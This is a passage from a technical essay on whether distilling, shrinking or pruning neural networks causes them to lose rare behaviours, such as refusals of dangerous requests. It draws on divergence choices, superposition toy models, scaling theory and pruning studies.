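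When the student does the sampling, a correct response can be missing because the student rarely produces it. According to *DIAL-OPD* (2026), scoring only the tokens the student sampled is now the practical default in on-policy distillation, because it avoids computing over the whole vocabulary. Song and Zheng show that if the teacher gives a sampled token a lower probability than the student does, the update lowers that token's score and raises all the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities. For example, the student might open its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". If its next most likely opening is "Sorry", most of the increase goes to "Sorry". But if the student gives "Sorry" a probability of one in a million and "Certainly" 0.5%, "Certainly" gains far more. Later updates can push "Certainly" down too, but each one requires another dangerous request, and those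 are rare.

A loss that scores only the student's top few tokens can miss mistakes in a similar way. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small maths model against a larger one using only the 16 tokens that the student ranked highest at each position. The two models ranked different next tokens first at about 14 per cent of positions. At 9 per cent of the disagreements they tested in detail, the teacher's top token was outside the student's top 16, so no term in the loss raised its probability. Inserting the teacher's token at one of these positions rescued failed solutions 5.3 percentage points more often than letting the student try again, compared with 1.4 points for disagreements in general. Much of the difference between these gains comes from how rarely the student recovered by itself at such positions.

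*Not All Disagreement Is Learnable* (2026) recommends going further and training only where the teacher's preferred tokens are already among the student's likely ones. This often beat the full loss while using 5 per cent of the tokens, and it may well be the right choice for average scores. But when a student has almost lost a refusal, the teacher's refusal tokens are no longer among its likely ones, so the rule excludes them from training.

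### Forward and reverse divergence

The formula at the start of this section is the forward divergence, which weights each output by the teacher's probability. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives the reverse divergence, which uses the student's probability instead. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two are equivalent only under assumptions that rarely hold in practice, including that the student has enough capacity to match the teacher.

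In the refusal example, the probabilities are symmetrical, so the forward and reverse divergences are both 4.5 nats. They differ when the teacher does something only occasionally. Suppose the teacher asks a clarifying question before answering one time in ten, and the student does so one time in a million. The forward divergence is 1.06 nats and grows without limit as the student's probability approaches zero. The reverse divergence is 0.105 nats and stays at about that value even if the student stops asking entirely.

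Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, introduced reverse divergence into large language model distillation because of this tolerance. They reasoned that a small student cannot cover everything a teacher might write, and that forward divergence forces it to try. In a toy case, the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student can form only one. Under forward divergence, the student learns one wide peak across both, with much of its probability in the gap where the teacher puts almost none. Under reverse divergence, it fits one peak and leaves out the other. They wanted the student to skip "long-tail variants" and get its main answers right. Their students outperformed conventionally distilled ones on instruction-following tests.

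Generalised knowledge distillation, introduced by Agarwal and colleagues, lets developers choose the divergence. On summarisation, moving from forward towards reverse divergence made the student's answers less varied and often better, but the best choice depended on the task. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that forward divergence spreads the student's probabilities out and reverse divergence narrows them. In its results, the choice of divergence affected this spread two to three times as much as the choice of whose answers the student trained on.

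Reverse divergence lets a student ignore outputs that the teacher is unlikely to give for a particular input, which is different from ignoring rare inputs. A confident refusal of a one-in-a-million request is the teacher's main output for that input, and the choice of divergence changes $D_k$ but not $f_k$. Reverse divergence can even penalise a failure to refuse more heavily than forward divergence does. If the teacher refuses all but one time in a million and the student refuses half the time, the forward divergence is 0.69 nats and the reverse divergence is 6.2, because the student keeps doing something that the teacher practically never does. The behaviours at risk from reverse divergence are those the teacher shows only some of the time, such as asking a question first or adding a caution.

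Current practice mostly uses reverse divergence on the student's own answers. Thinking Machines Lab applies it token by token, and cites Qwen results in which this method reached a higher maths score than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time (1,800 GPU hours against 17,920). The first stage of the lab's recipe trains the student on some 400,000 teacher-written examples, because this forward method can give probability to tokens that the student would otherwise never produce. The reverse stage then selects among the behaviours the student already has. A refusal that the student did not acquire in the first stage is unlikely to appear in the second, because the student has to write at least the beginning of one before the loss can reward it.

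### Decisions that turn on a few tokens

The calculation so far treats the answer as a single choice, but in a real answer that choice may occupy one token among hundreds. Suppose the student complies, writes 500 tokens, and disagrees with the teacher only on the first. Averaged over the answer, the 4.5 nats become 0.009 nats per token. If the bibliography skill saves 0.05 nats on every token of its answers, the dangerous request must now make up more than 1 prompt in 180 to compete. Summing over tokens instead doesn't help, because the skill's saving grows to 25 nats per answer and the ratio stays the same. Training on the teacher's own answers helps somewhat, since a refusal might be only 20 tokens long. That raises the average to 0.225 nats per token and lowers the break-even frequency to about 1 prompt in 4,500.

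The assumption that the whole penalty falls on the first token is plausible. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a student treats as pure arithmetic, forgetting that ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but the wrong final answer adds almost nothing to the loss because it follows predictably from the text before it. Similarly, the harmful details in a dangerous answer can add very little to the loss once the student has started to comply. The recipe also scores each token only by its own divergence, so the opening token gets no extra penalty for what it leads to.

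Rival skills may not spread their loss so evenly across tokens. Li and colleagues found that a fifth of token positions accounted for 94 per cent of the reverse divergence. *TIP* (2026) reports that training on fewer than 10 per cent of tokens, those where the student was confident and wrong, nearly matched training on all of them. If most skills also depend on a few tokens, dividing by length shrinks their loss along with the refusal's, and the break-even frequency stays closer to 1 in 90,000. Dividing by length puts the refusal at the greatest disadvantage against something like tone or style, which affects every token slightly.

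### Rewards with a ceiling

The refusal in the worked example is protected only because the loss for a mistake can reach several nats. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, and the reward usually has a ceiling. If a good answer earns 1 and a bad one 0, a student that learns to refuse gains at most 1 per dangerous request, and 0.98 in the example. If the bibliography skill raises the average reward on its prompts by 0.05, the refusal needs a frequency of about 1 in 20,000 to compete with it. Thinking Machines Lab also describes this feedback as sparse, because the student learns a fixed amount from each attempt and isn't told where its answer went wrong.

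Some distillation losses are also bounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the options in Agarwal and colleagues' method, compares each model with a mixture of the two. Its balanced form cannot exceed 0.69 nats, and it is 0.64 for the missed refusal. It also shrinks small divergences to about a quarter of their size, so learning the bibliography skill reduces the loss by less too, and the break-even frequency moves only to about 1 in 51,000. Song and Zheng describe several newer methods that damp extreme corrections to keep training stable, and observe that damping can weaken guidance towards useful continuations to which the student assigns low probability.

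*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that ignores the size of the gap between teacher and student. A token earned +1 if the teacher gave it more probability than the student did and −1 if it gave it less. Across five pairs of models on maths, this did about as well as reverse KL divergence (65.1 against 64.1 on one pair), and on code the results were nearly identical. In one experiment, rewarding only the tokens the teacher much preferred, fewer than 1.5 per cent of the total, was enough.

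This suggests that the student can learn without the heavy penalty for confident mistakes, but the result may not hold for rare requests. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the student repeatedly meets the same kinds of situation, and each encounter moves it in the right direction until it has moved far enough. They add that if the student met a situation only once, the size of the disagreement would be needed to determine how far it should move. A one-in-a-million request is much closer to that case than a maths problem is, and none of their experiments includes one.

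## Does superposition drop rare features or only blur them?

A behaviour with little loss weight may still survive in a small student if it doesn't need a dimension to itself. If a network drops a feature, its vector shrinks to zero and later layers can't read it directly. If the network only blurs the feature, the vector remains but overlaps with others, so later layers receive the signal mixed with interference. The threshold rule for dividing capacity allows both outcomes. Which one happens to a rare feature depends on how much interference increases the loss, and much of that can be worked out in a network with a single nonlinear step.

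### The ReLU toy model

The network in *Toy Models of Superposition* takes a list of *n* numbers, *x*, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into *m* numbers, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias, *b*, is a constant that the network learns for each output. Column $W_i$ is the vector of feature *i*, and the loss is

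$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance, $I_i$, has the same role as the weight $w_i$ in the linear network's loss. It is separate from frequency, which is 1 − *S*.

Storing one more feature lowers this loss on inputs where the feature occurs (the feature benefit), but raises it through interference if the feature's vector overlaps with others. In a linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit once every dimension is in use. The ReLU reduces interference by erasing negative false signals, so storing an extra feature can lower the loss overall.

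In the best-known run, there are 20 features and 5 dimensions, and feature $i$ has importance $0.7^i$, so the first feature matters almost 900 times as much as the last. The linear network keeps the five most important features however sparse the features are, and the ReLU network does the same when every feature is always present. As the features become sparser, the ReLU network stores more than five. The less important features overlap first, initially in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the most important ones begin to overlap only at higher sparsity. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaves in much the same way.

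All the features in these runs are equally sparse, so, like the quadratic model, they don't show what happens to one rare feature among common ones.

### Why sparsity makes overlap cheap

Two features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that the layer stores $x_1 - x_2$. If only feature 1 is present, with value 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, and both are correct. If feature 2 is also present, with value 0.5, the layer stores 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. When both features are present with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. If each feature is independently present on a share *p* of inputs, sharing adds an average squared error of $p^2/3$.

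The alternative is to store one feature and ignore the other. The bias can then do no better than output the ignored feature's average, *p*/2, which leaves a loss equal to the feature's variance:

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

When each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs (*p* = 0.01), ignoring a feature adds 0.0033 to the loss, while sharing a dimension adds 0.000033, a hundred times less. For two equally important features, sharing gives a lower loss whenever each is present on fewer than about 57 per cent of inputs.

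*Toy Models of Superposition* tests this case by training networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of one feature from 0.1 to 10 and the sparsity of both. Depending on these settings, that feature is not represented, shares the dimension, or takes all of it. The boundaries between these outcomes are sharp because each has its own loss curve, and the best outcome switches where two curves cross. The paper calls this a phase change.

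Now suppose one of the two features is common and the other is rare, with frequencies $p_c$ and $p_r$. They occur together on a share $p_c p_r$ of inputs, so sharing adds a loss of $p_c p_r/3$, while ignoring the rare feature adds about $p_r/3$. The ratio of the two losses is about $p_c$, which doesn't depend on how rare the rare feature is. If the common feature is present on a tenth of inputs, sharing removes 90 per cent of the loss from ignoring the rare one, whether the rare one appears once in a hundred inputs or once in a million. In their work on the phases of superposition, Guo and colleagues use a similar comparison to prove that, when features are independent and seldom present, storing exactly *m* features is never the best arrangement, because adding one more as the opposite of a stored feature always reduces the loss.

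So rarity alone is no reason to drop a feature if a free direction is available for it. But each dimension has only two directions, positive and negative, so a network with many more than two features per dimension runs out of free ones.

### The pentagon test

The most relevant experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* varies how often one feature appears. The model has two dimensions in which to represent five equally important features. When each feature is present on 5 per cent of inputs, the best arrangement of their vectors is a regular pentagon. The other vectors move away from the chosen feature's vector as that feature becomes more frequent, and closer as it becomes rarer, which blurs it more. When it is rare enough, the pentagon collapses, the other four features form two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's vector falls to zero.

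A rough calculation shows why. Neighbouring vectors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature, when present, puts about 31 per cent of its value on each neighbour's output as a false signal. The network can remove most of this with a negative bias, and can lengthen the vectors to make up for what the bias takes off the real signals. With the best settings, each occurrence of a feature still costs about 0.016 in squared error, compared with 0.33 for missing the feature altogether. The four common features therefore pay 4 × 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.0032 to make room for the fifth, and they would pay almost none of this as two opposite pairs. The fifth feature's place in the pentagon saves about 0.32 for each time it occurs. Its place stops being worthwhile when it is present on fewer than about 1 per cent of inputs, a fifth of the frequency of the others. (The real switching point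 will differ somewhat, because this ignores inputs with two features present and doesn't let the pentagon change shape.)

In the opposite pair, interference occurs only when both features are present, so it becomes rarer as the rare feature does. In the pentagon, the four common features interfere with one another and with the rare feature's output even when the rare feature is absent. The loss from this interference stays constant while the benefit of representing the rare feature shrinks towards zero.

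The product of frequency and importance doesn't by itself determine whether a network represents a feature. For example, one feature might appear on 1 input in 10 with importance 1, and another on 1 input in 1,000 with importance 100. Ignoring either adds about the same to the loss. But the common feature interferes with its neighbours a hundred times as often, while false signals on the important feature's output add a hundred times as much to the loss. A rare, important feature therefore causes little interference but needs a direction with unusually little interference from other features, and when space is short, no such direction may be available.

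The researchers found these networks hard to train, so they fitted each one several times and kept the best result. The collapse therefore occurs in the arrangement with the lowest loss, which a single training run may not reach.

### When the most frequent features go missing

A small experiment seems to show that frequent features are dropped before rare ones. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, trained the same ReLU network on five features in two dimensions, eight times for each setting, and gave the features different frequencies. When all the features were equally important, the network left out a few of the most frequent and stored the rest in superposition. Jain had expected the reverse and had no clear explanation.

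The formula for the cost of ignoring a feature accounts for much of this:

| Share of inputs with the feature | Loss from ignoring it | Loss if it grew in proportion to frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.167 |
| 67% | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.300 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The loss from dropping a rare feature is almost exactly proportional to its frequency. As frequency rises, the loss flattens, peaks at a frequency of two thirds, and then falls, because the bias can predict a feature that is nearly always present. Interference doesn't flatten in this way, because the more common a feature is, the more often it collides with its neighbours.

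Suppose a network has one dimension in which to store three equally important features, present on 90, 50 and 30 per cent of inputs. Storing the first two as an opposite pair gives a loss of 0.228, with 0.150 from collisions and 0.078 from ignoring the third. Storing the last two gives a loss of 0.148, with 0.050 from collisions and 0.098 from ignoring the most frequent. No other pair or single feature does better, so the network should leave out the most frequent feature. One reader of Jain's post had suggested that frequent features add the most loss when represented, and another that the bias compensates for leaving them out. Jain objected that the bias should then have had the same effect when importance varied, which it did not. But higher importance increases the loss from ignoring a feature, so it can outweigh the bias.

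In the same calculation, frequencies of 20, 10 and 1 per cent lead the network to drop the rarest feature. The reversal occurs only when features are present on a large share of inputs, and a warning sign that appears once in a million requests is far rarer than that. Jain's other results are less reassuring for rare features. With unequal frequencies, the network never stored all five features, although it can when they are equally sparse. It usually stored about three, and never more than four.

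### Features that matter only in some contexts

A feature's importance can also depend on context. Suppose that "mentions a solvent" affects the loss only in chemistry questions and "mentions a flame" only in cooking questions, although both appear equally often in each kind of question. Their errors never count at the same time, but sharing a vector could still increase the loss, because a flame mentioned in a chemistry question could be read as a solvent.

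A solvent feature and a flame feature can't share a dimension without interfering, because the layer would store their sum. In a chemistry question that mentions both, the flame distorts the solvent signal even though the loss gives the flame no weight there. Features can interfere whenever they are present together, even if only one of them matters. The network could instead store "solvent in a chemistry question" and "flame in a cooking question". These never occur together, so they can point in opposite directions without interfering, but the network has to work out the context before it can store them.

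A danger feature can gain from being narrower, because it then collides with fewer other features. But each narrow version needs its own place and is rarer than the broad feature it replaces.

### Weak and strong superposition

Results from a five-feature network might not hold for networks with thousands of features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the same kind of model with 1,000 or 10,240 features and as few as 8 dimensions. All features were equally important, but their frequencies fell with rank $i$, for example in proportion to $1/i^{\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall. Each input contained one feature on average.

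They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Enough weight decay produces weak superposition, in which the network stores only about as many features as it has dimensions. It keeps the most frequent features, and the vectors of the others shrink to nearly zero. They also ran weight decay in reverse, pushing the length of every vector towards 1. This produces strong superposition, in which every feature has a vector and the vectors overlap.

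In the weak regime, the network drops rare features. Its loss is close to the total frequency of the dropped features times 4/3, which is the average squared value of a feature when present (values run from 0 to 2 in these models). A thousand dropped features, each present on one input in a million, therefore raise the loss only as much as one dropped feature present on one input in a thousand. If α is greater than 1, theory predicts that the loss falls with width as $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$, and the networks closest to the ideal case matched this. At α = 1.2, a student with half its teacher's width would keep half as many features, but its loss would be only about 15 per cent higher.

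In the strong superposition regime, the network drops no feature completely, and the loss comes from overlap between feature vectors. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them can't be much below 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. Across a wide range of feature frequency distributions, the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m*, so halving *m* doubled it.

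The overlap isn't shared equally, however. Liu and colleagues found that the more frequent features, about $m^2/2$ of them in a layer of width $m$, had vectors longer than 1 and overlapped about as little as geometry allows. The rarer ones had shorter vectors and overlapped more, and in some networks their overlaps hardly shrank as the layer grew wider. Halving the width therefore cuts the number of well-separated features to about a quarter. A network with 1,000 features can separate about 200 of them well in 20 dimensions and about 50 in 10, and the features that are no longer well separated are those of middling frequency.

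When α was above about 1.5, most of the remaining loss came from the badly separated rare features, and the loss fell roughly as $1/m^{2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern but did not solve the model.

The strong superposition regime in these experiments comes partly from reversed weight decay, which pulls every feature's vector to full length, even if the network might not have stored that feature under the loss alone. So these runs don't show whether a network would store its rarest features without reversed weight decay.

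### Which regime are language models in?

Liu and colleagues studied four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, represented by its vector in the matrix that converts a model's final hidden state into token scores. Every token had a vector of substantial length, although the vocabulary was much larger than the number of dimensions, *m*. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*. After allowing a constant for each combination of model family and test text, the loss fell as 1/*m* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1. They concluded that these models are in the strong regime.

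This is decent evidence about tokens but much weaker evidence about features such as "this request is dangerous". Shi and colleagues note that the measurements support one interpretation of this output matrix and don't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. A token's vector can also be long for a reason unrelated to detecting anything. Liu and colleagues suggest that training may give an unimportant token a vector pointing away from the others, so that the token's score stays low when it is not wanted. A feature in a middle layer isn't guaranteed even a vector of this kind.

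### Partial and full representation

Guo and colleagues studied what happens between these regimes as a layer grows wider. In a narrow layer, features split into two groups. One group has vectors of ordinary length and the other has vectors of almost zero length, even if all the features are identical. This is partial representation. As the layer widens, more features join the stored group until every feature has a vector, at a critical width that grows roughly as

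$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features present on an input and *n* is the total number. With 10,000 features and 50 present at a time, the expression gives about 265 dimensions, though the true value differs by a constant factor. Features cross from ignored to stored gradually, without the abrupt jump of the pentagon test, though any single feature may still have either a full vector or almost none.

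The critical width is the layer width above which interference adds less to the loss than ignoring a feature does. Ignoring a feature adds the same loss at any width, while interference falls as the layer widens. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from ignored features, and above it, most comes from overlap between features. A teacher can be above the critical width and its student below it, in which case the student drops the rarest features first.

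When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies more unequal, the critical width rose, because the network needed more room before it was worth storing the rarest features. This fits Jain's finding that networks leave features out when frequencies are unequal. But the inequality Guo and colleagues tested is mild. In one of their main settings, the most frequent of 10,000 features is only about six times as frequent as the rarest. A danger sign ten thousand times rarer than an ordinary topic is well outside what they tested.

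Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated how many features distilled language models drop. They estimated that the teacher, Pythia-410M, had about 28,700 features in one middle layer, and that each dimension could carry about 27 of them. By this estimate, a student 128 dimensions wide, an eighth of the teacher's width, keeps about 3,400 features and drops about 25,000. But simple classifiers that read the student's hidden states could still recognise French, code, sports, legal text, medical text and questions. Accuracy changed by 1.3 percentage points on average.

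Sarkar and Deka conclude that narrow students lose thousands of fine-grained features but keep the broad categories, because hundreds of features support each category. If they are right, a specific warning sign is more likely to be lost than a broad one. Their evidence for the number of lost features is weak, because they tested no individual feature and, in toy models, their formula ranked the students well but its predictions had a mean error of 94 per cent. A student as wide as the teacher also fell well short of the teacher, so width was not the only cause of the losses they measured.

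### What blurring does to a danger detector

Even if a student stores the danger feature, interference can make it nearly useless. Guo and colleagues approximate the interference on a feature as random noise whose variance is the number of other features present times their average squared value, divided by the width. Suppose 50 other features are present, with the average squared value of 4/3 used in their model, and a dangerous request gives the danger feature a value of 1. Suppose also that one request in a million is dangerous and the network refuses when the noisy signal passes a threshold.

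| Width | Spread of the noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary requests refused per million, threshold 0.5 | Dangerous requests caught, threshold 0.5 | Dangerous requests caught if only one ordinary request per million may be refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.13 | 54 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 26,000 | 97% | 19% |
| 500 | 0.37 | 85,000 | 91% | 2% |

At a width of 4,000, the detector works. At a width of 1,000 with a threshold of 0.5, it catches nearly every dangerous request but refuses 26,000 ordinary requests for each dangerous one it catches, which no developer would accept. A stricter threshold stops the false alarms, but the detector then misses four out of five dangerous requests. The feature has the same vector and strength at each width, and only the noise differs.

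Training sets the threshold by lowering the loss. If a miss and a false alarm add the same amount to the loss, the best threshold at a width of 1,000 is about 1.42, and the network catches about 5 per cent of dangerous requests. A bias on the output has a similar effect. Shi and colleagues explain that a negative bias removes small false signals but also shrinks real ones. When a feature is rare, nearly all the signals that reach its output are false, so training favours a strong negative bias. A blurred danger feature can therefore behave almost like a dropped one.

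These numbers are illustrative. They assume overlaps as small as geometry allows, which is optimistic for rare features because they overlap more. But the noise approximation overstates how often large false signals get past the ReLU. A real request also spans many tokens and may activate several related features, which gives the network more than one chance to detect the danger.

### Stored is not the same as acted on

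Even if a network represents danger cleanly, that feature can't make it behave safely unless later layers use it. A common way to check whether a model holds some information is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the model's hidden states, as Sarkar and Deka did. But information can be readable in a network that has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained networks with a single hidden layer already contain enough information to read off whether any chosen pair of input features is present together. So a probe that can tell from a student's hidden states that a request is dangerous doesn't show that the student will refuse it.

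Computing with features also takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Adler and Shavit about families of simple logical tasks, such as checking whether both features are present in each pair on a list. A layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its width. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up for any such list can handle only about $m^2/\log m$ pairs, where *m* is its width. The theorem covers networks that must be able to perform any of a large set of tasks, so it doesn't set a limit for one particular student.

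Small trained networks show the same difference. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Training on squared error produced a network that computed the ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the other half. When the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors far more heavily, the network approximated the ReLU for all 100. Shi and colleagues report that each input then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and that the outputs rose only about 81 per cent as steeply as they should have.

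Squared error made the network drop half of the functions it had to compute, even though these inputs were all equally frequent and important. Turning a danger feature into a refusal is also a computation, so a student could lose that step while keeping the feature and passing a probe for it.

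## Do real networks learn frequent things first and forget rare things first?

In the toy networks of the last two sections, the experimenter knew how often every feature occurred. Nobody knows this for a language model, so the evidence from real networks is less direct. It comes from studies of the order in which networks learn skills as they get larger or train for longer, and of what they lose when engineers shrink them.

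### The quantization model

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. To explain both facts, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, conjecture that what networks learn comes in indivisible skills, which they call quanta. Examples would be continuing a numbered list or recalling one fact. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills that lower the loss most before the others. Some skills are useful on far more tokens than others, and the conjecture is that their frequencies follow a power law. The *k*-th most used skill helps on a share of tokens

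$$p_k \propto k^{-(a+1)}$$

Suppose that every skill takes up the same number of parameters and saves the same amount of loss each time it is useful. A network with *N* parameters then learns a number of skills, *n*, proportional to *N*, and has extra loss whenever a token calls for a skill it hasn't learned. The frequencies of the skills beyond the *n*-th add up to something proportional to $n^{-a}$, so the loss above its lowest possible value falls as $N^{-a}$, a smooth curve made of many small jumps.

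Michaud and colleagues first tested this on a task designed to fit it. Each input was 100 random bits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. The network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits, different for each subtask, was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with *a* = 0.4. Networks ranged from 10 to 500 neurons wide, and wider ones solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Each subtask went from unsolved to solved over a narrow range of widths. The results for width were noisier than those for the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which subtasks a small network learned.

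The evidence from language models is weaker. Across the six smallest Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which is the value of *a* if the theory is right. The seventh model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve. The theory was designed to produce such curves, so the fit doesn't do much to support it, and the researchers looked for a separate check. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways, assuming that these relied on the same skill. Group size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction, but also with many other values.

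The check also measures only how often one small model uses the skills it already has, not whether a larger model adds the next most frequent skills. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than just one, and Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete skills.

### What a smaller student would lose

If the model holds, the rarest skill a network learns has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(a+1)}$. A student with a tenth of its teacher's capacity therefore has a cut-off frequency $10^{a+1}$ times its teacher's, or about 12 times for *a* = 0.083. If the teacher's rarest skill helps on one token in 10 million, the student's rarest helps on about one in 830,000. With the exponent measured from the groups, the factor is 17, and an error of 0.2 either way in that exponent gives a range of 11 to 28.

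The student drops nine-tenths of the teacher's skills, but its loss above the floor rises by only 21 per cent, because the dropped skills are all rare. The capacity argument predicts this pattern.

However, the skills the student loses all fall within a narrow band of frequencies. It loses a behaviour needed five times as often as the teacher's rarest skill but keeps one needed twenty times as often. Whether a student loses a behaviour needed once in a million tokens therefore depends on how rare the teacher's rarest skill is. If the teacher had learned skills as rare as one in a billion, a student would have to be about 600 times smaller than the teacher to lose a one-in-a-million skill.

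These figures apply when all skills save the same loss per use. When they don't, loss weight replaces frequency. In the earlier worked example, a refusal saved 90 times as much loss per use as formatting a bibliography, so it would reach the cut-off at one-ninetieth of the frequency.

### Difficulty and parallel learning

Frequency probably isn't the only thing that determines the order in which networks learn skills. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, but noted that it might be more realistic to treat them as building on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the theory in this way and derive that a skill's priority in training is its frequency divided by its difficulty. Difficulty here means how much training the skill takes to acquire, given what the network has already learned. For example,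 a skill that is useful on 1 input in 10,000 and has a difficulty of 5 has twice the priority of a skill that is useful on 1 in 1,000 and has a difficulty of 100.

In one of their experiments, networks trained on 64 equally difficult parity tasks that appeared at different frequencies, and they mostly learned the more frequent tasks earlier (the rank correlation between frequency and time of learning was −0.80). In another, some tasks built on others. Networks learned the basic tasks first when questions about the basic and advanced tasks were about equally common. When questions about the advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of the advanced tasks first, apparently by a more direct route.

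This could let a network learn a rare safety behaviour earlier than its frequency alone suggests. Recognising a dangerous request may be a small step for a network that already understands chemistry and can tell what people are asking for. A student too small to acquire those skills would lose that advantage. Minniti and colleagues tested their theory only on parity tasks and on a small network that turned numerals into English words, so it is unclear how well the theory describes language models.

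Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, where they found that superposition can remove the frequent-first order altogether. They trained networks to reproduce 1,024 features, some much more frequent than others. A network with a dimension for every feature learned the features one after another, and midway through training it had learned about 400 and hardly started on the rest. Networks with only 128 to 512 dimensions, which had to represent the features in superposition, made progress on all of them at once, and for a while their loss was lower than the wide network's.

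The experiment has limited bearing on whether networks drop rare features. Chen and colleagues fixed the feature vectors in random directions at equal length, so a rare feature's vector could not shrink to zero, which is how the toy networks of the last section drop features. The narrow networks also stopped improving later in training, when their width became the constraint. The result suggests that a network in strong superposition can start learning a rare feature without delay, but it doesn't show that a network that also learns its feature vectors would keep that feature.

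### Frequency against importance in board games

AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Its network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations then chooses one. In board games, unlike in language, one can both count how often each position occurs and judge how much it matters. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied agents with networks of different sizes on four games.

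The frequencies of positions followed a power law, as word frequencies do. In Connect Four, the network's estimates of the winner were most accurate on the most frequent positions, and the error grew steadily as positions became rarer. There was no sharp cut-off, probably because positions are not independent skills. Larger agents generally had smaller errors. The most frequent positions come early in the game and are the hardest to work out by search, because so many continuations branch from them. The agents' accuracy on these positions suggests that frequency mattered more than difficulty, though what is hard for a search program may not be hard for a network.

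In Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Opening positions are the most frequent, but because pieces leave the board, games converge on a fairly small set of endings. These endings make up more than 80 per cent of positions ranked below roughly the hundredth most frequent. Larger agents predicted the endings better and the openings worse. This hurt their play, because a search can find the right move when few pieces are left, while a good opening is crucial. The largest agent's average loss fell over the course of training, but its loss on the openings fell at first, then levelled off and eventually rose.

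Here the average improved while the part that matters most got worse. But the capacity argument predicts that small networks lose important behaviours, and in this case the largest agents lost the openings. The openings were also the most frequent positions, not the rarest. Neumann and Gros suspect that shifting targets were the cause. As an agent's play changes, so does the likely winner from an opening position, whereas the outcome of an ending is nearly fixed, so the network can forget openings but not endings. They did not test this explanation directly, and leaving late positions out of the training data didn't solve the problem.

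The target stays the same when a student copies a fixed teacher, but it changes in iterated amplification, where each round produces a new system to imitate.

### What pruned image networks forget

Pruning shrinks a network during or after training by setting many of its weights to zero, often the smallest ones. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers gradually during training, removing between 30 and 90 per cent of the weights. Because networks trained in the same way differ by chance, they trained 30 at each pruning level and compared the groups. They used three image datasets, including ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

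For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the network's overall accuracy. They also counted the test images whose most common label across the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common label across the 30 unpruned ones. The ImageNet results were:

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, out of 1,000 | Images with a new usual label, out of 50,000 |
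|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Pruning 90 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by only four points, but it changed the label the networks usually predicted for a tenth of the images. Some classes gained accuracy relative to the average and others lost it. The average loss was larger than the average gain, so most of the harm fell on a small number of classes.

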